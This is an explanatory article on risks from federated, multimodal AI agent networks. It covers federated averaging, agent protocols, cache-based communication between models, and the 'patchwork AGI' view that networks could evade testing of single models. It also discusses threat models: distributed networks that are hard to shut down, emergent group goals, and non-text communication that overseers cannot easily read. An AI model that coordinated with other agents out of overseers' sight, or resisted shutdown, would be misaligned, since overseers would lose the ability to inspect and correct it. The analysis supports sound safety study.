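# Risks of interconnected, federated multimodal AI systems whose combined capability exceeds that of any single model

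## What counts as a joined system of multimodal models

A joined system of multimodal models is a group of AI models that handle text, images, sound, video or robot movement and work together by passing tasks and information to one another. The models may all run in one company's data centre or belong to many firms. Such a group can sometimes complete tasks that none of its members could alone, which raises a safety problem because developers and regulators mostly test models one at a time. Some researchers regard the network as a danger in its own right. Others think many limited models are safer than one very powerful one, and sceptics doubt that joining models adds much. They disagree partly about facts and partly because a few words are used loosely.

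### Models, agents and networks

Training produces a model, which is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text or sound, and a multimodal model is a single model that handles more than one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment backed by over 30 countries, distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model that processes text, images and audio, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and other software.

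Engineers can cover several modalities by training one model on all of them or by connecting specialised models. *Collaborative AI Agents and Critics for Fault Detection and Cause Analysis* (2026), a paper on finding faults in computer networks, favours connecting specialised models and uses agents to do so.

An agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps with tools and memory. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent as software that plans, acts and observes the outcome in a repeating loop. They use "plan" to describe a pattern of output, without implying human-like understanding.

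When several agents share a task, an orchestrator often divides it among them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report that none of the agents could have produced alone. Agent A has agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, agent D writes and runs code to find the trends, and agent A assembles the report.

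A group can also work without an orchestrator. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω), where A is the set of agents, E the environment they share, C the pattern of who can communicate with whom, and Ω the policy for dividing the work. If A has one member, the system is a single agent, however many tools it uses. If A has more members, C and Ω determine whether the agents work in isolation and pool their answers at the end, talk directly to each other, report to an orchestrator, or mix these arrangements.

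Reid and colleagues define a link in such a network as any channel through which one agent affects another, so two agents that never exchange a message are still linked if both edit the same file. Two copies of one model also count as two agents, since each runs with its own context, meaning the text and data available to it. A hundred copies of one model are therefore a network, but they share the same strengths and flaws. A network of differently trained models may behave quite differently, so evidence about one kind of network may not apply to the other.

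### Three meanings of "federated"

A federation is a union whose members keep control of their own affairs. AI researchers use "federated" to describe shared training, shared operation or shared governance, and a system can have any one of these without the others.

The oldest use of "federated" is in federated learning, where sites train a model together without sharing their raw data. *TAP* (2025) gives the example of hospitals and clinics, some of which hold image scans and others text reports. *Federated Prompt-Tuning with Heterogeneous and Incomplete Multimodal Client Data* (2026) formally defines the problem as finding one set of weights that suits the private datasets of n sites, where there are r modalities and any record may lack some of them. Each site adjusts the model on its own data, then a central server merges the adjustments and sends the result back, and the cycle repeats.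 The sites need no further contact once training ends, so federated learning alone does not make a model a joined system.

In shared operation, trained models run by different parties divide up live tasks. *Privacy-Enhancing Paradigms within Federated Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes this from federated learning, in which parties exchange model updates to build a shared model. Federated agents instead exchange tasks and messages to get something done now, so privacy protection has to cover their whole conversation as well as the training data. *Federation of Agents* (2025) describes one design for shared operation, which routes each task based on agents' capabilities, costs, and policy constraints.

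Training and operation are not completely separate. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) considers agents that gather experience inside separate organisations and could benefit from each other's experience. According to the paper, merging weights is not enough for this, because an agent's memory and tools also matter.

Reid and colleagues classify deployments by the least amount of shared governance that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, either negotiated among themselves or set by a mediating party. Open environments have no central authority, and an agent may interact with others that nobody vouches for.

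For questions of collective capability, a federated network is a set of models run by different parties that work together while each party keeps control of its own. This shared operation does not require shared governance, and often no common rules cover the network. For example, two firms whose agents trade over the open internet with no agreement between the firms have shared operation without shared governance. A company that runs a hundred agents of its own has neither, and most published experiments are of this type.

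### Collective capability and joint gain

Collective capability is what a group of joined models can do, measured on the group as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for tasks that a network routinely solves and no member can solve alone. They would call a network that solves a wide enough range of such tasks a "patchwork AGI", meaning a general intelligence made up of members that are not generally intelligent themselves.

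Joint gain is a narrower quantity: collective capability minus the capability of the best single member given the same computing budget. The closest published measure is the "collaboration gain" that Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose:

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

Φ_M is the group's performance, and Φ_S is the best result a single agent can reach with a budget equal to the whole group's. A Γ above 1 means that cooperation itself improved performance. Fan and colleagues use a ratio because it is simple, but they allow for other forms. A difference is easier to interpret when the concern is risk. A group that raises the success rate from 1% to 3% has a Γ of 3 but still nearly always fails, while one that raises it from 50% to 90% has a Γ of only 1.8.

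A group's performance has to be compared with that of its best member, since a group can beat its average member and still do worse than its best one. *MASTraceBench* (2026), a test of how groups of agents gain and lose quality during discussion, gives a case in which three agents start with proposals that score 100%, 33.3% and 33.3%. Discussion may raise a weak proposal to 66.7%, but the group's final answer may still be worse than its best agent's initial proposal.

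The budget has to be equal because extra computing helps a single model too. It is usually measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads or writes. Anthropic reports in *How we built our multi-agent research system* that a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. It also reports that agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. On one web-search test, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. Anthropic thinks such systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". The 90.2% figure is good evidence of collective capability but close to useless as a measure of joint gain, because it mixes the effect of cooperating with the effect of using more tokens.

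*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with five kinds of multi-agent system, giving each the same number of reasoning tokens. The test used text questions that require several facts in sequence. At every token budget except the smallest, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best.

They also offer a mathematical reason. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents in a group write from C. By a standard theorem, the data processing inequality,

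I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary cannot hold more information about the answer than the material it summarises, so an ideal reader of C makes no more errors than an ideal reader of M. Real models are not ideal readers. Tran and Kiela accept that a group may catch up when the material is long or noisy and a single agent uses it badly.

For federated multimodal systems, though, the argument has a larger gap, because it assumes that some single agent has C. If one firm holds the scans and another the patient records, or if the best reasoner cannot process sound, no member has C, and messages from other members add information that the recipient lacked. The theorem is strongest for copies of one model looking at the same text and gives little guidance about federated multimodal networks, where guidance is most needed.

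Equal budgets are also hard to arrange. Tran and Kiela found that a single Gemini 2.5 agent's visible reasoning levelled off well below the allowance they had requested, while a group produced more under the same allowance by making several calls. With mixed modalities, a second of video and a word of text take different amounts of computation to process, so money or chip time is probably a fairer measure than tokens.

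Joint gain indicates whether a network's ability comes from cooperation between models or from heavy use of computing, and so whether limits on joining models or limits on computing would reduce that ability more. It does not measure danger, because a network that can do serious harm is dangerous whatever the source of its ability.

### A worked example

Suppose a repair firm wants a system that reads a photograph of a damaged machine, transcribes an engineer's spoken notes, and writes code to schedule the work. All three steps must succeed, and each fails independently of the others. The firm has three specialist models, one for each step. Each model succeeds at its own step with probability 0.9 and at each of the other two with probability 0.2.

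| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Best specialist alone | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 3.6% |
| Each step goes to its specialist | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 72.9% |
| The same, with two hand-offs that each work 90% of the time | 0.729 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 59.0% |
| One generalist, 0.85 on every step | 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 | 61.4% |

The network with imperfect hand-offs has a joint gain of about 55 percentage points over the best specialist, even though nobody improved any of the models. A tester who examined the three models separately would have found that each almost always fails at this task, and someone worried about networks will point to that.

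In the last row, where a generalist is available, the joint gain is about minus 2 points, so the network is more complicated and does slightly worse. It would beat the generalist only if each hand-off worked more than about 92% of the time. The comparison also depends on the computing budget. If the network uses twice as much computing as the generalist, a fair comparison gives the generalist two attempts. The generalist then succeeds about 85% of the time, provided that the attempts are independent and the firm can recognise a good result. The network could not match that even with perfect hand-offs. Two attempts would raise the best specialist's success rate only to about 7%, because trying again does little to make up for a missing skill.

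Someone who prefers many limited models will notice that a person or a program can inspect the work at the hand-offs between them and stop it.

They can all calculate correctly and still disagree, because they differ over which alternative is realistic. The independence assumption is also disputable. A misread photograph may cause errors in the code another model writes, which would make the network perform worse than the table indicates. An orchestrator that checks each result and sends bad ones back would improve the network's performance.

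### Where the worry came from, and how little work there is

The best-known early version of this idea is the "collective superintelligence" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014). It consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general fields, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. This is a high bar, because existing systems include companies and scientific communities as well as individual people. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's notes on the chapter, summarises the claim that a collective does best at tasks that split into parallel parts, and improves when it gains members or organises them better. It also raises a doubt about collectives, because a single mind of comparable speed should be able to do anything the collective can, with less communication. A possible exception is that groups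 combine varied knowledge, but *Superintelligence 5* suggests that one fast system could probably vary its approach too. Tran and Kiela's theorem is a mathematical version of the same doubt.

Bostrom was writing about a hypothetical, but in 2025 and 2026 cooperating agents became ordinary products. One was Anthropic's research feature. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes another, in which a lead coding agent delegates to other agents that work in parallel. Security and standards bodies then began to work on such systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an April 2026 exercise in which Microsoft attacked a network of agents to find its weaknesses, and a February 2026 US programme on standards for agents.

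Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately built systems of connected agents outside coding. In those that did, one agent usually handed the whole case to another and did no further work on it.

Very little has been written about systems that are both federated and multimodal. *Collaborative AI Agents and Critics for Fault Detection and Cause Analysis* notes that most work on groups of language-model agents concerns text. Its own federated design combines modalities but serves one narrow purpose. *TAP* similarly notes that most applications of personalised federated learning involve a single modality and a single task. *FedUMM* (2026) is both federated and multimodal, and its method reached 97.1% of the performance of centralised training on questions about images. This result shows that separate sites can train a good model together, but it does not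 show what many finished models could do together.

Most of the evidence on how much AI systems gain by working together comes from agents that work in text and code, often copies of one model under one owner. Kim and colleagues tested 260 such set-ups with equal computing and found that performance relative to a single agent ranged from +80.8% on financial analysis to −70.0% on step-by-step planning. Applying results like these to federated multimodal networks is guesswork, since the gain there could be larger or smaller. Models trained on different modalities differ more in skill than copies do, which should raise the gain. But they also have to translate images and sound into something their partners can use, and each translation may lose detail, which could lower it.

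## How joined models pool knowledge and skills

A network's gains depend on how its models share knowledge and skills. Federated learning pools knowledge through the weights and produces a single model that one developer can test like any other. Shared operation pools knowledge at run time. The individual models don't change, and the combined ability lasts only while they stay connected.

### Federated averaging

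The standard way to pool through weights is federated averaging. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed it at Google for mobile phones, whose photos and typed messages make good training data but are often too private or bulky to collect. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server sends the current weights to a random selection of sites.
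2. Each of these sites trains the model on its own data, usually making several passes through it, and sends back the weights it ends up with.
3. The server averages these weights, counting each site in proportion to its number of training examples. The average is the starting point for the next round.

If site k has n_k of the n examples and its training ends at weights w_k, the new weights are

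w = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Suppose one weight ends up at 1.0 at a site with 300 examples and at 3.0 at a site with 100. The server sets its new value to (300 × 1.0 + 100 × 3.0) / 400 = 1.5, whereas a plain average would give 2.0. The server calculates every other weight the same way.

The average is weighted because, if every site takes one training step on all its data, the result is then exactly what a single computer would get from one step on the combined data. Sites usually take many steps between exchanges, which breaks this equivalence, but McMahan and colleagues found that the extra steps cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

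The sites must also start each round from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues showed why by averaging two small models that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on a different set of 600 images. The average did better on the full dataset than either model when both had started from the same random weights, but it did badly when they had started from different ones.

One reason averaging two models can fail is that networks can store the same skill in different places. Say one model has two internal units, the first responding to vertical lines and the second to horizontal lines, and another model has them the other way round. Both models work, but each unit in their average responds half to vertical and half to horizontal lines, so the averaged model can't tell the two apart.

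Two firms that trained their models separately therefore cannot pool them by averaging the weights, and if the models differ in size, the firms cannot even match up the weights. They could instead train one model to imitate the other's outputs, a technique called distillation.

Averaging also loses some of what the sites' models learned. In the example above, 3.0 may have suited the smaller site's data well, and 1.5 may suit neither site. If a clinic treats only a few patients, who have an unusual disease, averaging could erase most of what its model learned from them.

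The raw data stays where it is, but some information about it still gets out. McMahan and colleagues point out that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, by the same data processing inequality that Tran and Kiela applied to messages between agents. It usually contains much less, but even a little information can be enough to do harm. With a simple model that counts words, for example, an update can show exactly which words someone typed. Participants therefore have to trust whoever runs the server, as well as agree on the model.

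### When sites hold different modalities

Federated averaging assumes that every site can train every part of the model. A hospital with scans but no written reports cannot fully train a model that handles both scans and text. *Federated Learning in Big Model Era* (2023) adds that sites often have small datasets in a single modality. If such a site retrains a whole large model, the model may fit the site's few examples too closely and lose earlier abilities.

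The usual remedy is to freeze the large model and train small additions to it, known as adapters. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. In the most common design, LoRA, a site leaves a matrix W alone and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a thickness of 16, B and A together hold 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many.

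*FedUMM* applies this method to BLIP3-o, a model that can both answer questions about images and generate images. With eight sites, sharing only adapters cut traffic about 300-fold, from 28.6 to 0.094 gigabytes per round. Accuracy on questions about images was 80.2%, slightly higher than the 79.5% reached when the sites averaged all their weights.

The design also gives each modality its own adapter, and the server averages each type separately. Suppose site A has scans and reports, site B has only reports and site C has only scans. The server averages the text adapters from A and B, and the image adapters from A and C. Site B then receives an image adapter although it has no images, so it gains a skill it could not have learned from its own data.

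The arrangement's weak point is that only site A has scans paired with their reports. Only A's data can teach the model how the two relate, and the separate updates from B and C may disrupt what the model learns from A. *FedUMM* includes a shared "alignment token" to keep the adapters consistent, but its experiments use simulated sites, cover only images and text, and do not test sites that hold different modalities.

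Averaging adapters also introduces an error, because each site's correction to the model is the product of B and A. If B and A were single numbers, one site might learn 1 and 1, for a correction of 1 × 1 = 1, and another site with equally many examples might learn 3 and 3, for a correction of 9. The average correction is 5, but a server that averages B and A separately gets 2 × 2 = 4.

*FedUMM* came within about 3% of centralised training, as the previous section noted, but its results do not clearly show a benefit from pooling. One site training alone with adapters scored 81.9%, higher than the 80.2% for eight sites together and close to the 82.4% for centralised training. Accuracy also fell as the number of sites rose, from 81.7% with two to 79.1% with sixteen.

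These results provide little evidence about whether hospitals should work together, because the experiment divided one fixed dataset among more and more sites. It measured the harm from splitting data up. It did not measure the benefit of gaining data that a site could not otherwise use, which is the main reason to form a federation.

Some designs pool only part of what each site learns. In *Federated Multimodal Learning with Dual Adapters and Selective Pruning* (2025), each site trains two adapters. The server averages one across sites, while the other stays at the site and can retain patterns specific to the local data. This helps a clinic that treats an unusual disease, for example, but other sites learn less from that clinic's data.

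Sites have to agree on a good deal to work this way. NVIDIA, whose software ran the *FedUMM* experiments, advises them to settle an "update contract" before they start, covering what stays local, what each site may send, which parts of the model each site may change and how the server combines the results. The sites also need the same base model. A federation of this kind therefore seems unlikely to form by accident.

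### Hinton's argument about identical copies

Geoffrey Hinton (2023) argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that sharing weights gives digital systems a large advantage over people. Software can run on any suitable machine, so a developer can make thousands of identical copies of a model. Each copy can learn from different data, and the copies can then average their weight changes so that each one benefits from all the data.

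People cannot pool knowledge this way, because what a person knows depends on the particular connections in one brain. A teacher can only produce outputs, such as sentences, for a student to imitate, and Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process". He thinks this difference explains why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He also thinks large-scale digital systems may soon be much more intelligent than people.

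In a 2026 podcast, Hinton said that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their weights, according to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit per letter, so a 100-letter sentence carries about 100 bits. By these figures, one exchange of weights carries about as much information as ten billion such sentences.

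The ratio overstates the machines' advantage because it measures bits sent, not the amount learned. In the *FedUMM* experiments, the sites sent about 1/300 as much data and the model performed no worse. Still, even if only one bit in a million were useful, the copies would be sharing the equivalent of ten thousand sentences at a time.

The argument has other limits, some of which Hinton states. It applies only to identical models, and digital hardware needs a lot of energy and precise manufacturing. People also learn more from each experience. In a 2026 StarTalk interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said that a brain has about 100 trillion connections and relatively little experience to learn from. A large language model has about 1% as many connections and thousands of times as much experience. Models may partly make up for learning less from each experience by quickly sharing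 what they learn.

A more practical limit is that deployed copies of a model normally have fixed weights. If a hundred copies of a coding agent work all day, none learns from the others' mistakes unless someone saves notes for them or retrains the model. Hinton's argument therefore fits the training of a model, in one data centre or across the internet, better than it fits a network of finished agents.

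The models in a network run by different firms are not copies of one another, so they cannot merge what they know by taking an average. They have to learn from each other's outputs, much as people do, though they can do it faster. Distillation can also use the probabilities a model gives to every possible answer, which carry more information than the answer alone.

### One request, step by step

Finished models whose weights cannot be merged can still work together on a task. For example, the repair firm from the previous section might now use models belonging to several other companies. An engineer could send a photograph of a faulty pump and a recording of its noise, and ask what to repair first.

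In the first step, discovery, the firm's orchestrator looks up which models are available, using descriptions that their owners have published. One model accepts photographs of machinery and returns text, and two accept sound.

The orchestrator then splits the request into three parts: describe the visible damage, identify the noise, and work out a cause from both. The first two can run at the same time, but the third needs their results.

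The orchestrator then picks a model for each part, a step called routing. The choice may depend on cost and policy as well as skill, as in *Federation of Agents*. For example, the orchestrator might have to rule out the cheaper audio model because the firm does not allow recordings to leave the country.

The orchestrator sends each model its file and an instruction. The image model returns "oil below the left housing", and the sound model returns "regular knocking, about twice a second".

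In the last step, the orchestrator combines the two replies with what it learned about pumps in training, and concludes that a worn bearing is shaking the shaft and has damaged a seal. Unless the engineer replaces the bearing first, a new seal will soon fail too. Neither the image model nor the sound model could have reached this answer from its own input, because only the image showed the oil and only the recording contained the noise.

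Here the models pool different skills and access to different inputs. Their weights don't change, and nothing remains after the task unless someone stores it.

Information can be lost or distorted at every step. A published description may exaggerate what a model can do. An orchestrator that cannot process images must decide what to ask about a photograph without access to it, and the reply may omit anything the orchestrator did not ask about. Similarly, describing a knock as "about twice a second" would leave out the real clue if the knock came slightly later on each turn of the shaft.

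This kind of pooling needs far less cooperation than federated learning. The owner of the sound model only has to accept requests, and does not need to use the same base model as anyone else or know what the larger task is. Such networks are therefore easy to build, but a developer may have no idea what its model is helping to do.

### Joining modalities through text

Researchers were connecting models of different modalities before the current generation of agents. In *Socratic Models*, Zeng, Attarian and colleagues (2022) connected them through ordinary language, with no additional training. To caption a photograph, they first used an image model to score how well it matched each entry in long lists of places and objects. A template turned the best matches into a short written description, and a language model wrote several possible captions from it. The image model then picked the caption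 that best matched the photograph.

That last step makes up for some of the loss. The language model had only a few words to go on, so it could easily add something that was not in the picture. Scoring its captions against the original image gives the system a chance to reject such mistakes, but it cannot restore a detail that no caption mentions.

In *HuggingGPT*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) gave the language model more control by using ChatGPT to coordinate models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. ChatGPT planned the tasks, used the site's written descriptions to choose a model for each, and wrote the final reply after the models had run.

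In one example from the HuggingGPT paper, a user supplies a picture of a boy and asks for a picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose, followed by a spoken description. One model extracts the pose, another generates the new picture from it, a third writes a description and a fourth reads it aloud. ChatGPT coordinates the models through text, but the pose and the new picture pass between them as files, which loses less detail than if ChatGPT had to describe the boy's pose in a sentence.

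Shen and colleagues acknowledged that the system was slow, because each request took several calls to ChatGPT, and that it depended on ChatGPT making a good plan. The length of ChatGPT's prompt also limited how many models it could consider. These systems were federated only in a weak sense, because one research team assembled and ran each system, even though the component models had many different makers.

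Some of these connections between models are no longer necessary, since a single model can now process text, images and audio. A firm now has more reason to add a second model when another party has data or tools it cannot access directly than when its first model cannot handle images.

### MCP and A2A

*HuggingGPT* needed custom code to connect its parts. Agent protocols replace much of that code with shared standards, so agents and tools from different makers can work together without a separate arrangement for each pair.

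Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. A tool provider runs a small program that lists each tool's name, purpose and required inputs. The agent's software fetches this list and adds it to the text the model works from. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the software sends it to the provider and returns the result to the model.

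Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for connecting AI agents, in April 2025. Each agent has an "agent card" that lists its skills, its address, the kinds of input and output it handles and how callers should identify themselves. A caller sends the agent a task, which may take seconds or days, and the agent reports whether the task is in progress, complete or waiting for more information. Agents do not have to reveal their memory, tools or internal workings, which suits firms that want to cooperate without giving away their methods.

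Both protocols have since moved to neutral ownership. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, took over A2A in June 2025, and MCP went to a new fund under the same foundation that December.

In the faulty pump example, the protocols would help with finding agents and handing off work. The orchestrator would still have to split the task, route the parts and combine the results, which are the steps that require most of the judgement. The protocols also do not verify that an agent can do what its card lists.

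Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, describe MCP and A2A as text protocols and argue that fixed templates are not enough for open-ended cooperation, because language is ambiguous. This account is fair for language models working together but less complete for multimodal networks, since both protocols can also carry images and sound. An agent can forward the engineer's recording instead of describing it, if the receiving agent can process sound. Most of the information loss then happens later, when the receiving agent reports its findings in words.

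The standards appear to be ahead of their use, given how few companies Reid and colleagues found connecting agents outside coding.

### Exchanging internal representations

A growing group of researchers wants models to communicate without words. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) describes text as a "lossy projection" of what a model has computed. The next model has no access to anything the text omits.

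The alternative is usually to share the model's KV cache. As a language model reads, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token at each layer. To produce the next token, it compares its current state with the stored keys and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. The cache is much bigger than the text. A model with 28 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer keeps about 57,000 numbers for each token, while the token itself can be recorded as one number that identifies it in a vocabulary of perhaps 150,000.

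Copies of one model can use each other's caches directly. *Agent Primitives* (2026) joins one agent's cache to the cache of a second agent's instructions, renumbers the positions to form a single sequence, and lets the second agent continue from there. This works because the model generates each token from the cache and does not need the original words.

Different models store things differently, so they need a translator. Fu and colleagues trained a neural network for this purpose and left the two language models unchanged. At each layer it chooses to modify, it adds a correction to the receiving model's cache:

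C_new = C_R + F(C_R, C_S)

C_R is the receiver's cache, C_S is the sender's, and F is the translator. Adding to the receiver's cache matters a great deal, because replacing it with a translated version of the sender's gave an average accuracy of only 20.7%, which is worse than guessing on tests with four options per question.

The main experiments used small text models. On average across four multiple-choice tests, a receiver with 0.6 billion weights scored 37.0% alone, and a sender with 0.5 billion scored 41.6%. The pair scored 42.6% when the sender wrote a text analysis for the receiver, and 48.0% with the cache method. On one of the tests, the cache method took 0.40 seconds per question, compared with 1.52 seconds with text.

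A control experiment in the same paper suggests that most of the 11-point improvement over the receiver alone came from extra training and computation rather than from knowledge passing from one model to another. Ordinary extra training with no partner raised the receiver to 41.5%, and pairing it with a copy of itself through a translator raised it to 46.4%. Only about the last 1.5 points depended on having a different model as the partner.

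When both models have read the same question, the sender's cache can add only the results of the sender's own training and processing. The cache, like a message, should be more useful when the sender has read something the receiver has not.

In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) designed a translator for that situation, which is closer to how agents work. It sends a summary of the information that the receiver lacks, and in early experiments it was 8.5 times faster than text. A cut-down version took up 13 megabytes, compared with 956 megabytes for the translator that Fu and colleagues used, which was nearly as large as the receiving model.

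The number of translators is a further difficulty. If every pair of models needs a translator in each direction, ten models need 90. *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) mentions an approach that maps every model's cache into one shared space. If each model had one translator into that space and one out of it, ten models would need only 20. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) avoids training translators by blending the two caches with a simple formula, but this works only if the caches have the same shape.

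Fu and colleagues found that a much weaker sending model can make a stronger receiving model perform worse, whether they communicate through text or caches.

Sharing caches is attractive for multimodal networks because a sound model's cache might preserve the timing of the pump's knock more precisely than the phrase "about twice a second" does. This is still speculation. Fu and colleagues leave cache sharing between models that handle images or robot movement to future work.

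Sharing caches also requires closer cooperation than exchanging messages, because someone must have access to the inner workings of both models. Companies that sell access to a model normally return only its outputs, and A2A is designed on that assumption. Cache sharing is therefore likely to spread first among models that one company owns or whose weights are public. As of October 2026, according to *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, the agents in every deployed system of language models still exchanged only text. People can read that text, but they would need further tools to interpret a cache.

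## The view that a network could become dangerous before any single model does

Some researchers think the first truly dangerous AI system may be a network of models that each pass their tests, so testing models one at a time could miss it. They make two claims that need different evidence: that connected agents could do far more than any one of them alone, and that a group of agents could pursue goals that none of its members has.

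### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, set out the case for the first claim in December 2025. They observe that most safety methods assume AGI will arrive as a single system built by one institution. That institution could measure what the system can do, correct its behaviour and add safeguards before releasing it. If general intelligence instead appeared in a network of agents with many owners, no one would have the same opportunity. Their argument rests on four premises:

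1. **Skills are uneven across agents.** A model may reason at PhD level on hard problems and make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. Agents also differ in their tools and their scaffolding, which is the software that directs a model's work. Scaffolding that improves an agent in one field can make it worse in others.
2. **Specialists are cheaper.** A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often buy one that is good enough. Even if frontier models become much cheaper, specialised ones may still cost slightly less.
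3. **Protocols lower the cost of joining.** The spread of standards such as MCP and A2A may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves.
4. **A better orchestrator could raise collective capability suddenly.** The network may already contain the skills and lack only a program that sends each task to the right agent.

The paper's small-scale example is a financial report that took four agents to produce. If a network handled enough kinds of work to count as a patchwork AGI, people might not recognise it as one at first.

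A calculation shows how the fourth premise could hold. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all succeed. Each step has one specialist that succeeds 95% of the time, while any other agent succeeds 30% of the time. An orchestrator that picks the right specialist half the time gets each step right with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.625, so it completes about 0.9% of jobs. A new orchestrator that picks correctly 95% of the time raises the probability per step to 0.9175, and the network then completes about 42% of jobs. The specialists have not changed, so retesting them would not detect the network's improvement.

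A single model would make the same jump if its own success rate per step rose from 62.5% to 91.75%, so sudden gains are not unique to networks. But a developer that trains a better model can test it before release, while an outsider can cause a sudden gain in a network by publishing a better orchestrator without telling the developers of any of the agents it uses.

Tomašev and colleagues also think a patchwork AGI might not need an orchestrator, since agents could borrow or buy skills directly from each other. Some members could be people. If agents set the objectives and hired human experts only for narrow or physical tasks, the network would still count as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. It could also avoid some of the problems of large companies, because agents exchange information quickly and one coordinator can deal with every member without layers of managers.

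The timing depends on adoption costs. When firms adopted electricity and information technology, they first had to reorganise, and measured productivity fell before it rose. If agents remain expensive to deploy, the network will stay sparse and the danger will come later. If standards bring the cost close to zero, the network could grow faster than people build safeguards, including the controlled markets that Tomašev and colleagues propose. The limited use that Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 is consistent with slower growth.

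### Model limits that no longer hold

A network can become generally intelligent first only if single agents remain limited for long enough. As evidence that they were limited, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models' time horizon on software tasks was below 3 hours. An agent with a 50% time horizon of 3 hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert 3 hours.

That limit is out of date. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks this measure, put GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its current tasks, which the best models had begun to outgrow, don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

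The premise that skills are uneven has held up better. METR, which draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Agents also do worse on messy tasks than on well-specified ones.

Better agents make a network more capable, but they also reduce the number of tasks that need one. A single agent with search and code tools can now write the financial report unaided. For work in text and code, a network therefore seems less likely than it did in 2025 to reach general intelligence well before a single model does. The argument has weakened less where the parties hold different data or control different machines, because a better model does not give its owner access to other parties' data or machines.

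*From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the idea to agents that are already AGI. If specialising made them more efficient, they would have to coordinate, and could form groups such as fully automated corporations. This version does not depend on the limits of current models. However, it no longer includes the claim that a network could become dangerous before any single model does, since each member would already be a powerful system that its developer had reason to test.

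### A version for finance

In *The gathering swarm*, a 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Mohammed Gharbawi makes a version of this argument for financial regulators. He challenges the assumption that AGI will be a single, identifiable entity, and compares networks of agents to ant colonies. Ants coordinate by leaving chemical trails that influence where other ants go, so the colony needs no leader. Trading agents could affect each other similarly through prices, without exchanging messages.

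Gharbawi warns that tests of individual agents would miss a collective intelligence that developed in small steps. A distributed system would also have no single point of failure, because other parts could take over if one failed. Gharbawi counts this as an advantage, but it would make a harmful network harder to shut down.

The warning is stronger than the evidence for it. Gharbawi cites systems that manage logistics, traffic signals and trades, but concedes that they "clearly do not have the agency and intentionality" that general intelligence requires. Critics add that a distributed system might fragment as its parts develop conflicting goals. Gharbawi replies that human societies handle this problem with shared norms and institutions. But people spent centuries building those institutions, and agents that connect through a protocol may have nothing comparable.

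Fragmentation is a weaker objection if the concern is a financial crisis. Gharbawi mentions the 2008 crash, which happened without banks sharing a plan. When many firms sell the same asset to protect themselves, they can drive down its price and force others to sell, even if none of them wants a crash. Faster trading agents could plausibly do the same. This makes the finance version of the argument more convincing as a warning about accidents than as a forecast of AGI.

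### Capabilities and goals that belong to no single agent

The claim that a group could have its own goals needs a separate argument. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) discusses this claim under the name "emergent agency". The paper calls a behaviour emergent if a group shows it and no member does when viewed alone. For example, a termite colony can build a mound, which no single termite can do. Assuming that the colony's goal is to build a mound helps predict much of what the colony does, but assuming that a single termite has this goal doesn't help predict its movements.

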